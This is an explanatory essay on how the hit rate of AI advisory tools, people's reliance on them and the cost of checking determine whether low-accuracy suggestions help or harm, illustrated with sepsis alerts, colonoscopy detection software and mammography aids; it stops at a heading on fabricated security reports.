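# When low-hit-rate AI suggestions help or harm human judgment

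## Hit rates and how advice-taking is measured

Many AI assistants give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a hospital program warns a doctor that a patient may be getting worse, or a coding tool points to a line that may contain a security flaw. An assistant's hit rate (p for short) is the share of its suggestions that are correct and useful by some stated standard. Some assistants in everyday professional use have very low hit rates.

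One example comes from breast cancer screening in Germany, where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses whether to call her back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. The system's "safety net" shows an alert when the radiologist has judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rates it as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

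Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. That is a hit rate of about 9%. It is a floor, since the count leaves out any cancers behind the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, but roughly nine alerts in ten were wrong. Even so, the 204 cancers were about an eighth of all those found in the group, and each was on a scan that a radiologist had just passed as normal. (The second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.)

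An assistant that is wrong nine times in ten can still seem well worth having, but another with the same record could waste hours of people's attention and lead them to abandon correct judgments. To explain the difference, one has to measure how good the suggestions are separately from what people do with them.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A good detector can still have a low hit rate, because the hit rate depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among the cases examined.

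Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a program that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians did not see the scores during the test. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more out of 100 as an alert. At that threshold, the program flagged 62% of hospital stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 87.6% of stays without sepsis (its specificity).

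| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Only 650 of the 4,482 alerts were right, or 14.5%, which means about six false alarms for every true one. The program was wrong about just one sepsis-free stay in eight. But there were 29 sepsis-free stays for every stay with sepsis, and one-eighth of a very large group is still a lot of people. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

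p = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, has a hit rate of 83% when the base rate is 50%.

Patients under 34 are a clearer example. Sepsis occurred in just 54 of their 7,647 stays. Specificity was 99.2%, and the program gave the wrong verdict on only about 99 stays, yet only 22.9% of its alerts were right.

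The hit rate also depends on what counts as one suggestion. The table counts each hospital stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues checked each stay hour by hour for whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, the hit rate fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a doctor experiences when getting repeated alerts about the same patient.

A hit rate also depends on the standard for "correct". In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research agent on 700 questions listed as unsolved in a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. After an automatic check had thinned out the results, human mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 proposed solutions. They found 63 (31.5%) technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the question that Erdős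 did not intend, often a trivial one, which left 13 (6.5%). Only four of the 13 looked like new solutions that the agent had found by itself, so a strict reader could call the hit rate 2%. Five mathematicians who graded one of the solutions could not agree on whether it was technically correct, even after debating it.

### Why strong models can have low hit rates

People tend to bring a strong model their hard questions, and its hit rate on those may be very different from its overall hit rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave a pre-release version of the same model 68 open conjectures, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. The model settled two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 for each conjecture, and four other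 strong models settled none.

That 3% is a share of attempts, not suggestions. The models had to write their proofs in a form a computer could check, so no faulty proof would have reached a mathematician as a success. Most users have no such filter, and they seldom know how many failures lie behind the successes they hear about. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

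In their further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some on larger budgets, success varied widely between conjectures, which an average hit rate doesn't show. The model settled one of the conjectures in all six attempts but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others.

Some systems are designed to send people the hard cases. Eisemann and colleagues describe decision referral, in which software classifies the scans it can sort with high confidence and leaves the uncertain ones to radiologists. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham (2026) describes a related procedure for statistical tests, where an AI scores items and a decision-maker sends selected ones to a human after seeing the score. Suppose a model is right on 960 of 1,000 cases, and only 5 of its 40 errors fall among the 950 cases with high confidence scores. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but a person who sees only the other 50 cases will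 find it wrong on 35 of them, so its hit rate for that person is 30%.

The German safety net's hit rate also excludes easy successes, but in a different way. The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious but displayed only 2,233 alerts, because it shows none to a radiologist who has already called the scan suspicious. The 9% therefore covers only scans where the software disagreed with a radiologist, which is a much harder test than all scans.

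### Calibration and discrimination

When a hit rate mixes easy and hopeless cases, a confidence score can help tell them apart. The score can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. If an assistant labels a hundred suggestions "10% likely", about ten of them should be correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones. An assistant with a hit rate of 10% could label every suggestion "10% likely" and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels wouldn't help the user decide which suggestion to look at first. Another assistant that put every correct suggestion at 95% and every wrong one at 80% would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, similarly warns that a model may separate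 high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still mislead clinicians about how large the risk is.

Both ideas apply to people too. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They were right about 30% of the time at confidence 2 and 82% of the time at confidence 7, so their confidence helped predict whether they were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20, where zero would be perfect calibration.

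A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The sepsis program had an AUC of 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues calculated it by hospital stay and 0.62 when they did so hour by hour.

### The judge-advisor experiment

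To find out what people do with suggestions, researchers mostly use a design that psychologists developed for advice between humans, the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who makes the decision and the "advisor" is the source of the advice. It has three steps:

1. The judge sees the problem and gives a first answer alone.
2. The judge sees the advice.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

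*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures advice-taking in a way typical of current studies. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction about them and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. The radiologists with the safety net followed nearly the same sequence in real work.

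The first answer matters because someone whose final answer matches the machine's may have changed their mind completely or may have thought the same all along.

When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost 200 euros, an AI estimates 300, and the homeowner settles on 240. The weight of advice is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4, so the homeowner moved 40% of the way to the AI's estimate. A neighbour who started at 235 and also settled on 240 has a weight of 5/65, or about 0.08. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used this measure because two people can finish equally close to a model's prediction after giving it very different amounts of weight.

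A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it outright. The weight can fall outside that range, for instance when someone moves away from the advice. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which takes the formula from 1997 work by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer, caps such values, as is common. The formula is also unreliable when the advice is very close to the first answer. A homeowner who starts at 200, hears 202 and settles on 205 gets a meaningless weight of 2.5, and if the advice equals the first answer, the weight can't be computed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore dropped cases where the advice was less than five units from the first answer before reporting average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

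Yes/no answers need something else, because nobody can move 40% of the way from "genuine" to "fake". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

- **Switching to right advice** (they call it relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- **Keeping one's own right answer** (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person ended up right.

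Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because those cases don't show which one the person relied on. In the experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose 16 on which it was right exactly half the time, so that right and wrong advice would both come up often enough. People who saw the advice without an explanation switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6% of the time and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time.

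When an adviser is usually wrong, a competent person will be right and get bad advice far more often than they will be wrong and get good advice. How often they give up right answers then matters much more than how often they accept good corrections, and even a fairly small tendency to give up right answers can cancel everything gained from the rare good suggestion.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this design: committing to a first answer changes the task, and people may cling to that answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings people see the recommendation from the start and make no independent first judgment. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore overstate how stubborn people are when the AI's answer comes first.

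### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the trouble with averages

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It includes treating the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, as when a doctor assumes a patient is fine because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number or answer on a later judgment, and it can affect even someone who intends to ignore what they saw.

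Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case like this. A person who follows a good adviser on a close call may have made the best available choice and still be wrong, and calling that over-reliance seems harsh. They propose comparing how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree with how often an ideally rational person would do so given the same information. The objection is fair, though the case-by-case definition is more common and easier to count.

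Asking people how much they trust the assistant does not measure how much they rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Someone short of time, for example, may follow advice they do not trust. In the hotel-review experiment, people with more trust in the AI switched to right advice more often but kept their own right answers less often.

Average behaviour is hardly better as a guide. Take 100 suggestions with a hit rate of 10%, so that 10 are right and 90 are wrong, and two users who each accept 20. Anna accepts 9 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 2 right and 18 wrong, which is what he would expect from picking at random. Their acceptance rates are identical. What separates them is the recognition rate (s), the share of good suggestions a person accepts, and the false acceptance rate (f), the share of bad ones.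 Anna's are 90% and 12%, and Ben's are both 20%. The acceptance rate blends the two:

acceptance rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same equation for people who mark AI answers as correct or incorrect, and measures their discrimination as s − f, which is 0.78 for Anna and zero for Ben. When p is 10%, f gets 90% of the weight in the equation, so the acceptance rate mostly reflects how often a person accepts bad suggestions and is a poor measure of whether they notice good ones.

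Guo and colleagues divide the loss in a similar way. Suppose a perfect judge could use the available information to accept the 10 right suggestions and nothing else. Anna and Ben each accept 20, so at least 10 of the suggestions each of them accepts must be wrong. Guo and colleagues call the loss from accepting too many suggestions reliance loss. They call the loss from not choosing the best 20 discrimination loss, and Ben's is far larger than Anna's. The two losses need different remedies. Telling Ben that only one suggestion in ten is right might persuade him to accept 10 instead of 20, but if he still picks at random, he can expect nine of those 10 to be wrong.

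## When a suggestion is worth checking

Anna told good suggestions from bad ones far better than Ben did. Whether either should have looked at the suggestions also depends on how much a good one helps, how much harm a bad one does and how long checking takes.

Consider a programmer whose assistant suggests causes for faults in a piece of software. Let V be the gain from a good suggestion that the programmer would not have found alone, L the loss from accepting a bad one, and c the cost of checking, which the programmer pays every time. Compared with ignoring the assistant, the average value of checking one suggestion is:

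value = p × s × V − (1 − p) × f × L − c

The first term is the chance that the suggestion is right and the programmer accepts it, times the gain. The second is the chance that it is wrong and the programmer accepts it, times the loss. If the programmer rejects a suggestion, right or wrong, they lose only the time spent checking it.

Suppose the assistant's hit rate is 10%. Accepting a right suggestion saves a programmer 100 minutes, accepting a wrong one wastes 40 minutes, and checking a suggestion takes 3 minutes. Two programmers, Clara and David, each accept 80% of the right suggestions, but Clara accepts 5% of the wrong ones and David accepts 20%.

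- **Clara:** 8 − 1.8 − 3 = +3.2 minutes per suggestion
- **David:** 8 − 7.2 − 3 = −2.2 minutes per suggestion

Clara and David use the same assistant and recognise its good ideas equally often, but over 100 suggestions Clara gains more than five hours and David loses more than three and a half.

Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the hit rate at which checking starts to pay:

break-even hit rate = (c + f × L) / (s × V + f × L)

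For Clara this is 5/82, or 6.1%. For David it is 11/88, or 12.5%. The assistant's 10% falls between the two.

V counts only right answers that the person would not have found alone. If Clara would have found half of the right answers just as quickly without help, the average V drops to 50 and her 3.2-minute gain becomes a 0.8-minute loss. The German safety net largely avoids this problem because it shows an alert only after a radiologist has judged the scan normal.

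*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a theoretical model that produces a similar split between workers. Each worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Access to the AI makes workers who catch errors easily more valuable to their employer, but it can make those who catch few errors less valuable, even though everyone in the model acts rationally. One reason is that the worker and the employer may assign different values to V and L. A worker who loses little from a mistake has little reason to look for it.

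### Three ways to treat a suggestion

Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A test is worthwhile only when the probability falls between them. The doctor should neither test nor treat if it is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

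Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give a formula for the lower threshold that has the same form as the break-even hit rate. The test's sensitivity corresponds to s, its false positive rate to f, and the harm of treating a healthy patient to L. They trace the core of the formula to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the value of tornado forecasts.

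Their upper threshold also carries over. It is the hit rate above which a person should accept suggestions without checking them:

upper threshold = ((1 − f) × L − c) / ((1 − f) × L + (1 − s) × V)

With the numbers above, Clara should check suggestions when the hit rate is between 6% and 60%, and David when it is between 12.5% and 56%. David's range is narrower at both ends because his checks are less reliable. Neither should accept this assistant's suggestions unchecked, because doing so would lose them an average of 26 minutes per suggestion.

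### Being stricter or checking twice

David could try to get better at spotting wrong suggestions, or he could demand more evidence before accepting one. Signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments separate signals from noise, distinguishes the first change, in discrimination, from the second, in strictness. Greater strictness lowers both s and f.

How strict a person should be depends on the hit rate. They should accept a suggestion only if what the check found is at least (1 − p) × L / (p × V) times as likely with a good suggestion as with a bad one. For David, this threshold is 36/10, or 3.6. With an assistant that was right half the time, it would be 0.4, so someone who switches from that assistant to David's should require evidence nine times as strong.

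The theory usually assumes that impressions of good and bad suggestions follow bell curves of equal spread. If they do, David could be stricter and accept 53% of the good suggestions and 5% of the bad ones without any new skill. His average result would rise from −2.2 minutes to about +0.4. Ben picks at random, so being stricter would lower s and f at the same rate. With these values, his best policy is to ignore the assistant.

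Another option is for David to check a second time, but only the suggestions that passed his first check. That is 26% of them, so the average checking time rises only from 3 minutes to 3.8. If the second check is as good as the first and independent of it, s falls to 64%, f falls to 4%, and the average value becomes +1.2 minutes. (Clara would lose a little by doing the same, since she already accepts so few bad suggestions.)

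The two checks are probably not independent. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence for medical tests because it simplifies the mathematics, but warn that real test results may be correlated. An explanation that fooled David once will probably fool him when he rereads it. He would do better to check in a different way the second time, for instance by running the program.

### How long to check

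So far c and f have been constants, but people usually catch more errors when they check for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search for a hidden mistake, where the chance of having missed it falls exponentially with time. In one worked example, a mistake takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake.

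Above that level, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. In the same case, it is about 12 minutes for a source that is wrong 10% of the time and only about twice that, 23 minutes, for one that is wrong 90% of the time. The model assumes that the person repairs a faulty draft and uses it, so it fits a report with a wrong figure better than a suggestion that someone can drop.

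Underestimating the error rate loses much more time than overestimating it. Suppose again that 10% of drafts are wrong. By Lijo's formula, a person who thinks the rate is 1% checks too little and loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the time lost to missed errors. A person who expects every draft to be wrong checks too much and loses 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI model as the checker. When told that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

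Some evidence suggests that people respond to these factors too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which participants engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A person's false acceptance rate therefore depends partly on c and L, and may change when the person moves to a different task.

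Higher stakes do not always justify more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored information, finds that when the checker is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, the rational choice is to decline without checking, because even a favourable check would leave too much risk. Lijo's model has no such limit, because in it enough time will uncover almost any mistake. If Clara's f is stuck at 5%, her checks stop being worthwhile when a wrong suggestion would lose her more than 111 minutes. David's stop being worthwhile above 28 minutes.

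### Ten suggestions instead of one

Assistants often produce a list of suggestions. Suppose Clara receives ten suggestions about ten different faults, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance that she accepts at least one bad suggestion is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37%. David's chance of accepting at least one is 86%. Clara gains 32 minutes from an average list, even though she will often accept a bad suggestion somewhere in it.

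The errors may not be independent. If the assistant has misread how the program works, all ten suggestions may be wrong for the same reason. At the extreme, if the ten are either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one hit falls from 65% to 10%. Clara would still gain 32 minutes on average by checking all ten, but nine times in ten she would find nothing useful. Correlation can also raise the chance of a hit. If the ten suggestions are rival explanations of a single fault and exactly one must be true, a hit is certain.

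When the suggestions in a list are either all right or all wrong, the first checks also give evidence about the rest. If Clara rejects the first suggestion in such a list, the chance that the others are right drops from 10% to 2.3%. After she rejects a second, it drops to about 0.5%, and the other eight are no longer worth her time.

### Which suggestion to check first

When several suggestions compete to solve the same problem, it seems natural to start with the one that has the best average payoff. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed that this can be a mistake. In one example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one:

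- **Alpha** costs 15 to research and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- **Omega** costs 20 to research and saves 240 with a probability of 20%, but otherwise nothing.

Discounted for research time, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should still research omega first, even though it fails four times in five. If omega succeeds, the firm can skip alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth slightly more (56.3) than starting with alpha (55.9).

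Weitzman's general rule gives every option an index called its reservation price. For an option that either succeeds and pays R or fails and pays nothing, and with no discounting, the index is:

reservation price = R − c / p

The searcher checks the option with the highest index first and stops once the best result so far exceeds the index of every remaining option. Suppose checks are always accurate and take 3 minutes. A suggestion with a 10% chance of saving 100 minutes then has an index of 70, and one with a 50% chance of saving 40 minutes has an index of 34. The searcher starts with the 10% suggestion, even though its average net gain is lower (7 minutes against 17). If all successful suggestions would save the same amount of time, the searcher starts with the one that has the highest probability of success per minute of checking.

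A searcher who can open only some of Weitzman's boxes can't rely on the rule, because it assumes the search can continue. A firm with time to research only one technology should choose alpha, and a programmer with time for only one check should check the 50% suggestion. Weitzman also assumes that one option reveals nothing about another and that the searcher must inspect an option before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops the second assumption and finds that the best order and the best stopping point can both change.

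### Averaging or choosing

A programmer must accept or reject a suggested cause, but someone given a suggested number can compromise between it and their own estimate. Research on advice often recommends averaging the two. This can lead to large errors when the adviser's hit rate is low.

Suppose a repair will cost 100 euros and a homeowner guesses 80. An AI adviser's estimate is 100 a tenth of the time, and otherwise 40 or 160 equally often. The homeowner could ignore the advice, average it with their guess, move a quarter of the way towards it, or (with perfect judgment) adopt it only when it is right. The table shows the size of the resulting error in euros.

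| Rule | Advice is 100 | Advice is 40 | Advice is 160 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advice | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Move a quarter of the way | 15 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Perfect selection | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Averaging raises the mean error from 20 to 28, while perfect selection lowers it to 18. The quarter-weight rule does better than perfect selection, even though it requires no ability to recognise good advice. It works here because the adviser's misses fall evenly on both sides of the truth, and moving a small way from 80 towards 160 brings the estimate closer to the truth. If every miss were 40 instead, the mean error would be 28.5 with the quarter-weight rule, 37 with averaging and still 18 with perfect selection.

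Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, use the word "bracketing" for cases where two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. They point out that the average of the two estimates must then have a smaller error than the judges have on average. With estimates of 80 and 160, for instance, the average is 120 and its error is 20, while the two separate errors average 40. But the homeowner's own error was already 20, so a good judge may gain nothing from averaging with a bad one.

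Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, build on Soll and Larrick's model of when a person should average their own estimate with an adviser's and when they should choose one of the two. If both people's estimates are centred on the truth and their errors are independent, averaging is more accurate unless one person's error variance (the average squared error) is more than three times the other's. Above that ratio, it is better to use only the more accurate person's estimate. The ratio in the repair example is 8.1, well above three.

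Bednarik and Schultze also give the best fixed weight, which depends on the same ratio. For the repair example it is 1/9.1, or about 11%. This is lower than a quarter because their formula minimises squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. If errors are independent and unbiased, as they assume, the best weight is never zero, because even a poor adviser adds some information. They note that people seldom know the ratio exactly, and a badly misjudged weight can do worse than plain averaging.

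Experiments with human advisers mostly involve people of similar ability, which helps explain why averaging has such a good reputation. In Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students estimated the dates of historical events, then revised their estimates after seeing those of other, about equally accurate students. Their mean error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and the best weight, about 0.44, would have reduced their errors by only another 3–6%.

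In a later experiment, Yaniv replaced the real advice with numbers made by adding a fixed amount to each person's first estimate or subtracting it. By design, half of this advice pointed away from the truth. The mean error fell only slightly, from 65.6 years to 63.4. People gave somewhat more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth, but the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Advice from a usually wrong assistant may be more like these artificial numbers than like the real advice.

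### Working with unknown values

In practice, few people know V, L or f. Medicine has had threshold formulas for half a century, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the probability at which a doctor should treat, despite several attempts to measure it.

When a value is unknown, one option is to ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. Lijo recommends this for the time it takes to fix a missed error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. A manager may have no idea whether the real figure is 50 minutes or 200, but may be quite sure that it is below 600.

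The hit rate is easier to measure, but a short trial gives only a rough estimate. If 5 of an assistant's first 50 suggestions are right, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 3% to 22%, a range that includes both Clara's and David's break-even points. The formula also assumes that people with an assistant otherwise work as before, so it leaves out any loss from their investigating less on their own.

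It is also easy to underestimate c, the time lost by checking, because three minutes spent on one suggestion can't be spent on another or on the programmer's own ideas. If Clara could have gained 7 minutes by using that time elsewhere, c should be 7, and her average result falls from +3.2 to −0.8.

Long lists may also make Clara less careful. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people check less well under mental load and time pressure. With c at 3 minutes, Clara's gain disappears once she accepts 14% of the bad suggestions, which is still a smaller share than David accepts.

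## The cost of checking in medicine and software

Clara and David needed three minutes to check a suggestion. In real work a check can take less than a second or more than a day, so two assistants with similar hit rates can take up very different amounts of people's time. Software that looks for growths in the bowel and AI-written reports of security flaws are useful to compare because most suggestions have been wrong in both.

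### Alerts that take seconds to dismiss

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth.

Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, examined recordings of 40 colonoscopies in which doctors had used detection software during a randomised trial. They counted an average of 27.3 false alerts per procedure, or about 2.4 per minute of withdrawal. The bowel wall set off 88% of them, and material left in the bowel set off the rest. Only 1.6 false alerts per procedure needed a closer look, which took an average of 4.8 seconds. These closer looks took about 8 seconds per procedure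 in total, and the researchers put the increase in withdrawal time at a negligible 1%.

Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, point out that false alerts in this analysis outnumbered true ones by 25 to 1. The hit rate was about 4%, less than half that of the German safety net. Yet the doctors lost almost no time, because they were already looking at the spot the software had marked and could usually recognise a fold or a bubble at a glance.

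Hsieh and colleagues are less sure that the alerts are harmless. Hassan's team analysed only 40 of the trial's 342 procedures with the software, and the procedures with more false alerts tended to last longer (a correlation of 0.5). That doesn't prove the alerts caused the delay, since a poorly cleaned bowel sets off more false alerts and may also take longer to inspect. The 8 seconds also leave out the time doctors spent glancing at the other 26 or so false alerts. But if each glance took half a second, all the false alerts together would still take up only about 3% of the withdrawal time.

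The hit rate again depends on what counts as one suggestion. Hsieh and colleagues found between 0.07 and 0.2 false alerts per procedure in trials that reported them as a side result, but 26 or 27 in studies designed to count them. More than 90% of false alerts last less than half a second, so a study that ignores brief ones will report very few. With the same number of true alerts, a hit rate of 4% under the higher counts would be more than 80% under the lower ones.

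### Whether the alerts help

*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 21 randomised trials with more than 18,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients when they used the software and in 35.9% when they did not. If the software adds 8 seconds of looking to each procedure, doctors spend about an extra minute and a half for each additional patient found to have an adenoma.

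Maas and colleagues then ran their own trial under everyday conditions, with experienced doctors at seven hospitals and 497 patients in the final analysis. The doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. The trial was probably too small to be strong evidence against the software, because the researchers had planned for a detection rate of 18% without it, about half the actual figure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 7.8 percentage points to a gain of 9.3, which includes the 8-point gain in the pooled trials.

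Other results from routine practice are mixed. Young, Edwards and Singh (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, describe one hospital where the detection rate fell from 35.2% to 30.3% with the software. Doctors there may have inspected the bowel less thoroughly because they were relying on the software. In two other comparisons, with 2,262 patients in total, detection was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with the software as without it.

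Trials published in 2026 have not settled the question. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* (Spataru, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two randomised trials, one combining the software with a technique for washing the bowel and the other with colour-enhanced imaging. In each, the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose by about four or five percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Doctors in the first trial did find more adenomas per patient (1.39 against 1.05). The review also reports that the American Gastroenterological Association would not recommend for or against routine use, because the evidence on outcomes such as cancer rates was so uncertain.

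Part of the uncertainty is about V, the gain from a good suggestion. According to Young and colleagues, the software most clearly improves detection of adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, and the evidence on more dangerous growths conflicts. In one trial of 3,059 patients, doctors found advanced adenomas in 6.6% of patients when they used the software and 4.9% when they didn't. The Biomedical Scientist's *No improvements for colonoscopies with AI* describes another trial of more than 3,000 people, all with a positive stool test, in which the software did not significantly affect how often doctors found advanced growths.

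Young and colleagues cite a 2023 survey about one system in which more than 80% of gastroenterologists were concerned that there were too many false alerts. It is less clear that the alerts tire doctors. Hsieh and colleagues mention a study in which doctors reported no extra fatigue, but question its objectivity because supporters of the software ran it. Young and colleagues describe two analyses in which doctors working without the software found fewer adenomas as the day went on, while those working with it showed no clear decline.

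*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that false alerts can do harm. The study compared standard colonoscopy with two detection systems in 3,047 patients. Both systems had caught every growth when tested without a doctor, but one produced far more false alerts than the other.

| | No software | Noisier system | Quieter system |
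|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Rate of needless removals | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |
| Mean inspection time (minutes) | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Inspection took half a minute longer with either system, so lost time can't explain why only the one with fewer false alerts helped. Chung and colleagues suspect that repeated false alerts drew the doctors' attention away from real growths, much as hospital staff become desensitised to alarms. The system that didn't help produced ten times as many false boxes lasting between a tenth of a second and one second, which is long enough to notice but usually too short to judge. However, the study covers only two products, which may differ in other ways that matter.

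### Marks on mammograms

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has been in clinical use since 2000. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes an early study by Freer and Ulissey (2001) in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers before they saw the marks and the other eight with the software's help, an increase of 19.5%. With the software, they called back 7.7% of the women for more tests, up from 6.5%. Among the women who had a biopsy, the share with cancer stayed at 38%.

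Later results were similar but less impressive. *Screening mammograms* (2006) covered 21,349 mammograms. Radiologists found 105 cancers alone and eight more with the software, and the recall rate rose to 10.8%.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a harder test. Nineteen radiologists read old scans that had passed as normal, including some from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With the software's marks, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. In this report's terms, s rose by 10 percentage points and f by 7.

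These changes look less favourable when cancer is as rare as it is in real screening. In the German screening programme, about six women in 1,000 had cancer. Among 1,000 such women, the same changes would find 0.6 more cancers and recall 70 more healthy women, or well over 100 for each extra cancer. The actual number of extra recalls per cancer would be lower, since these radiologists recalled far more women in the test than radiologists do in practice. Radiologists can reject a bad mark quickly, and most of the harm came from the bad marks they accepted.

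A large study in 2015 found no benefit from this generation of software.

The German safety net interrupts radiologists much less often than the older software, which placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case in the test with 19 radiologists. The safety net showed one alert for every 117 women. Radiologists accepted 48% of its alerts, compared with 2.6% of the marks in Freer and Ulissey's study. Its hit rate is still only about 9%, but its alerts are rare enough that radiologists can examine each one properly.

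### Fabricated reports at curl

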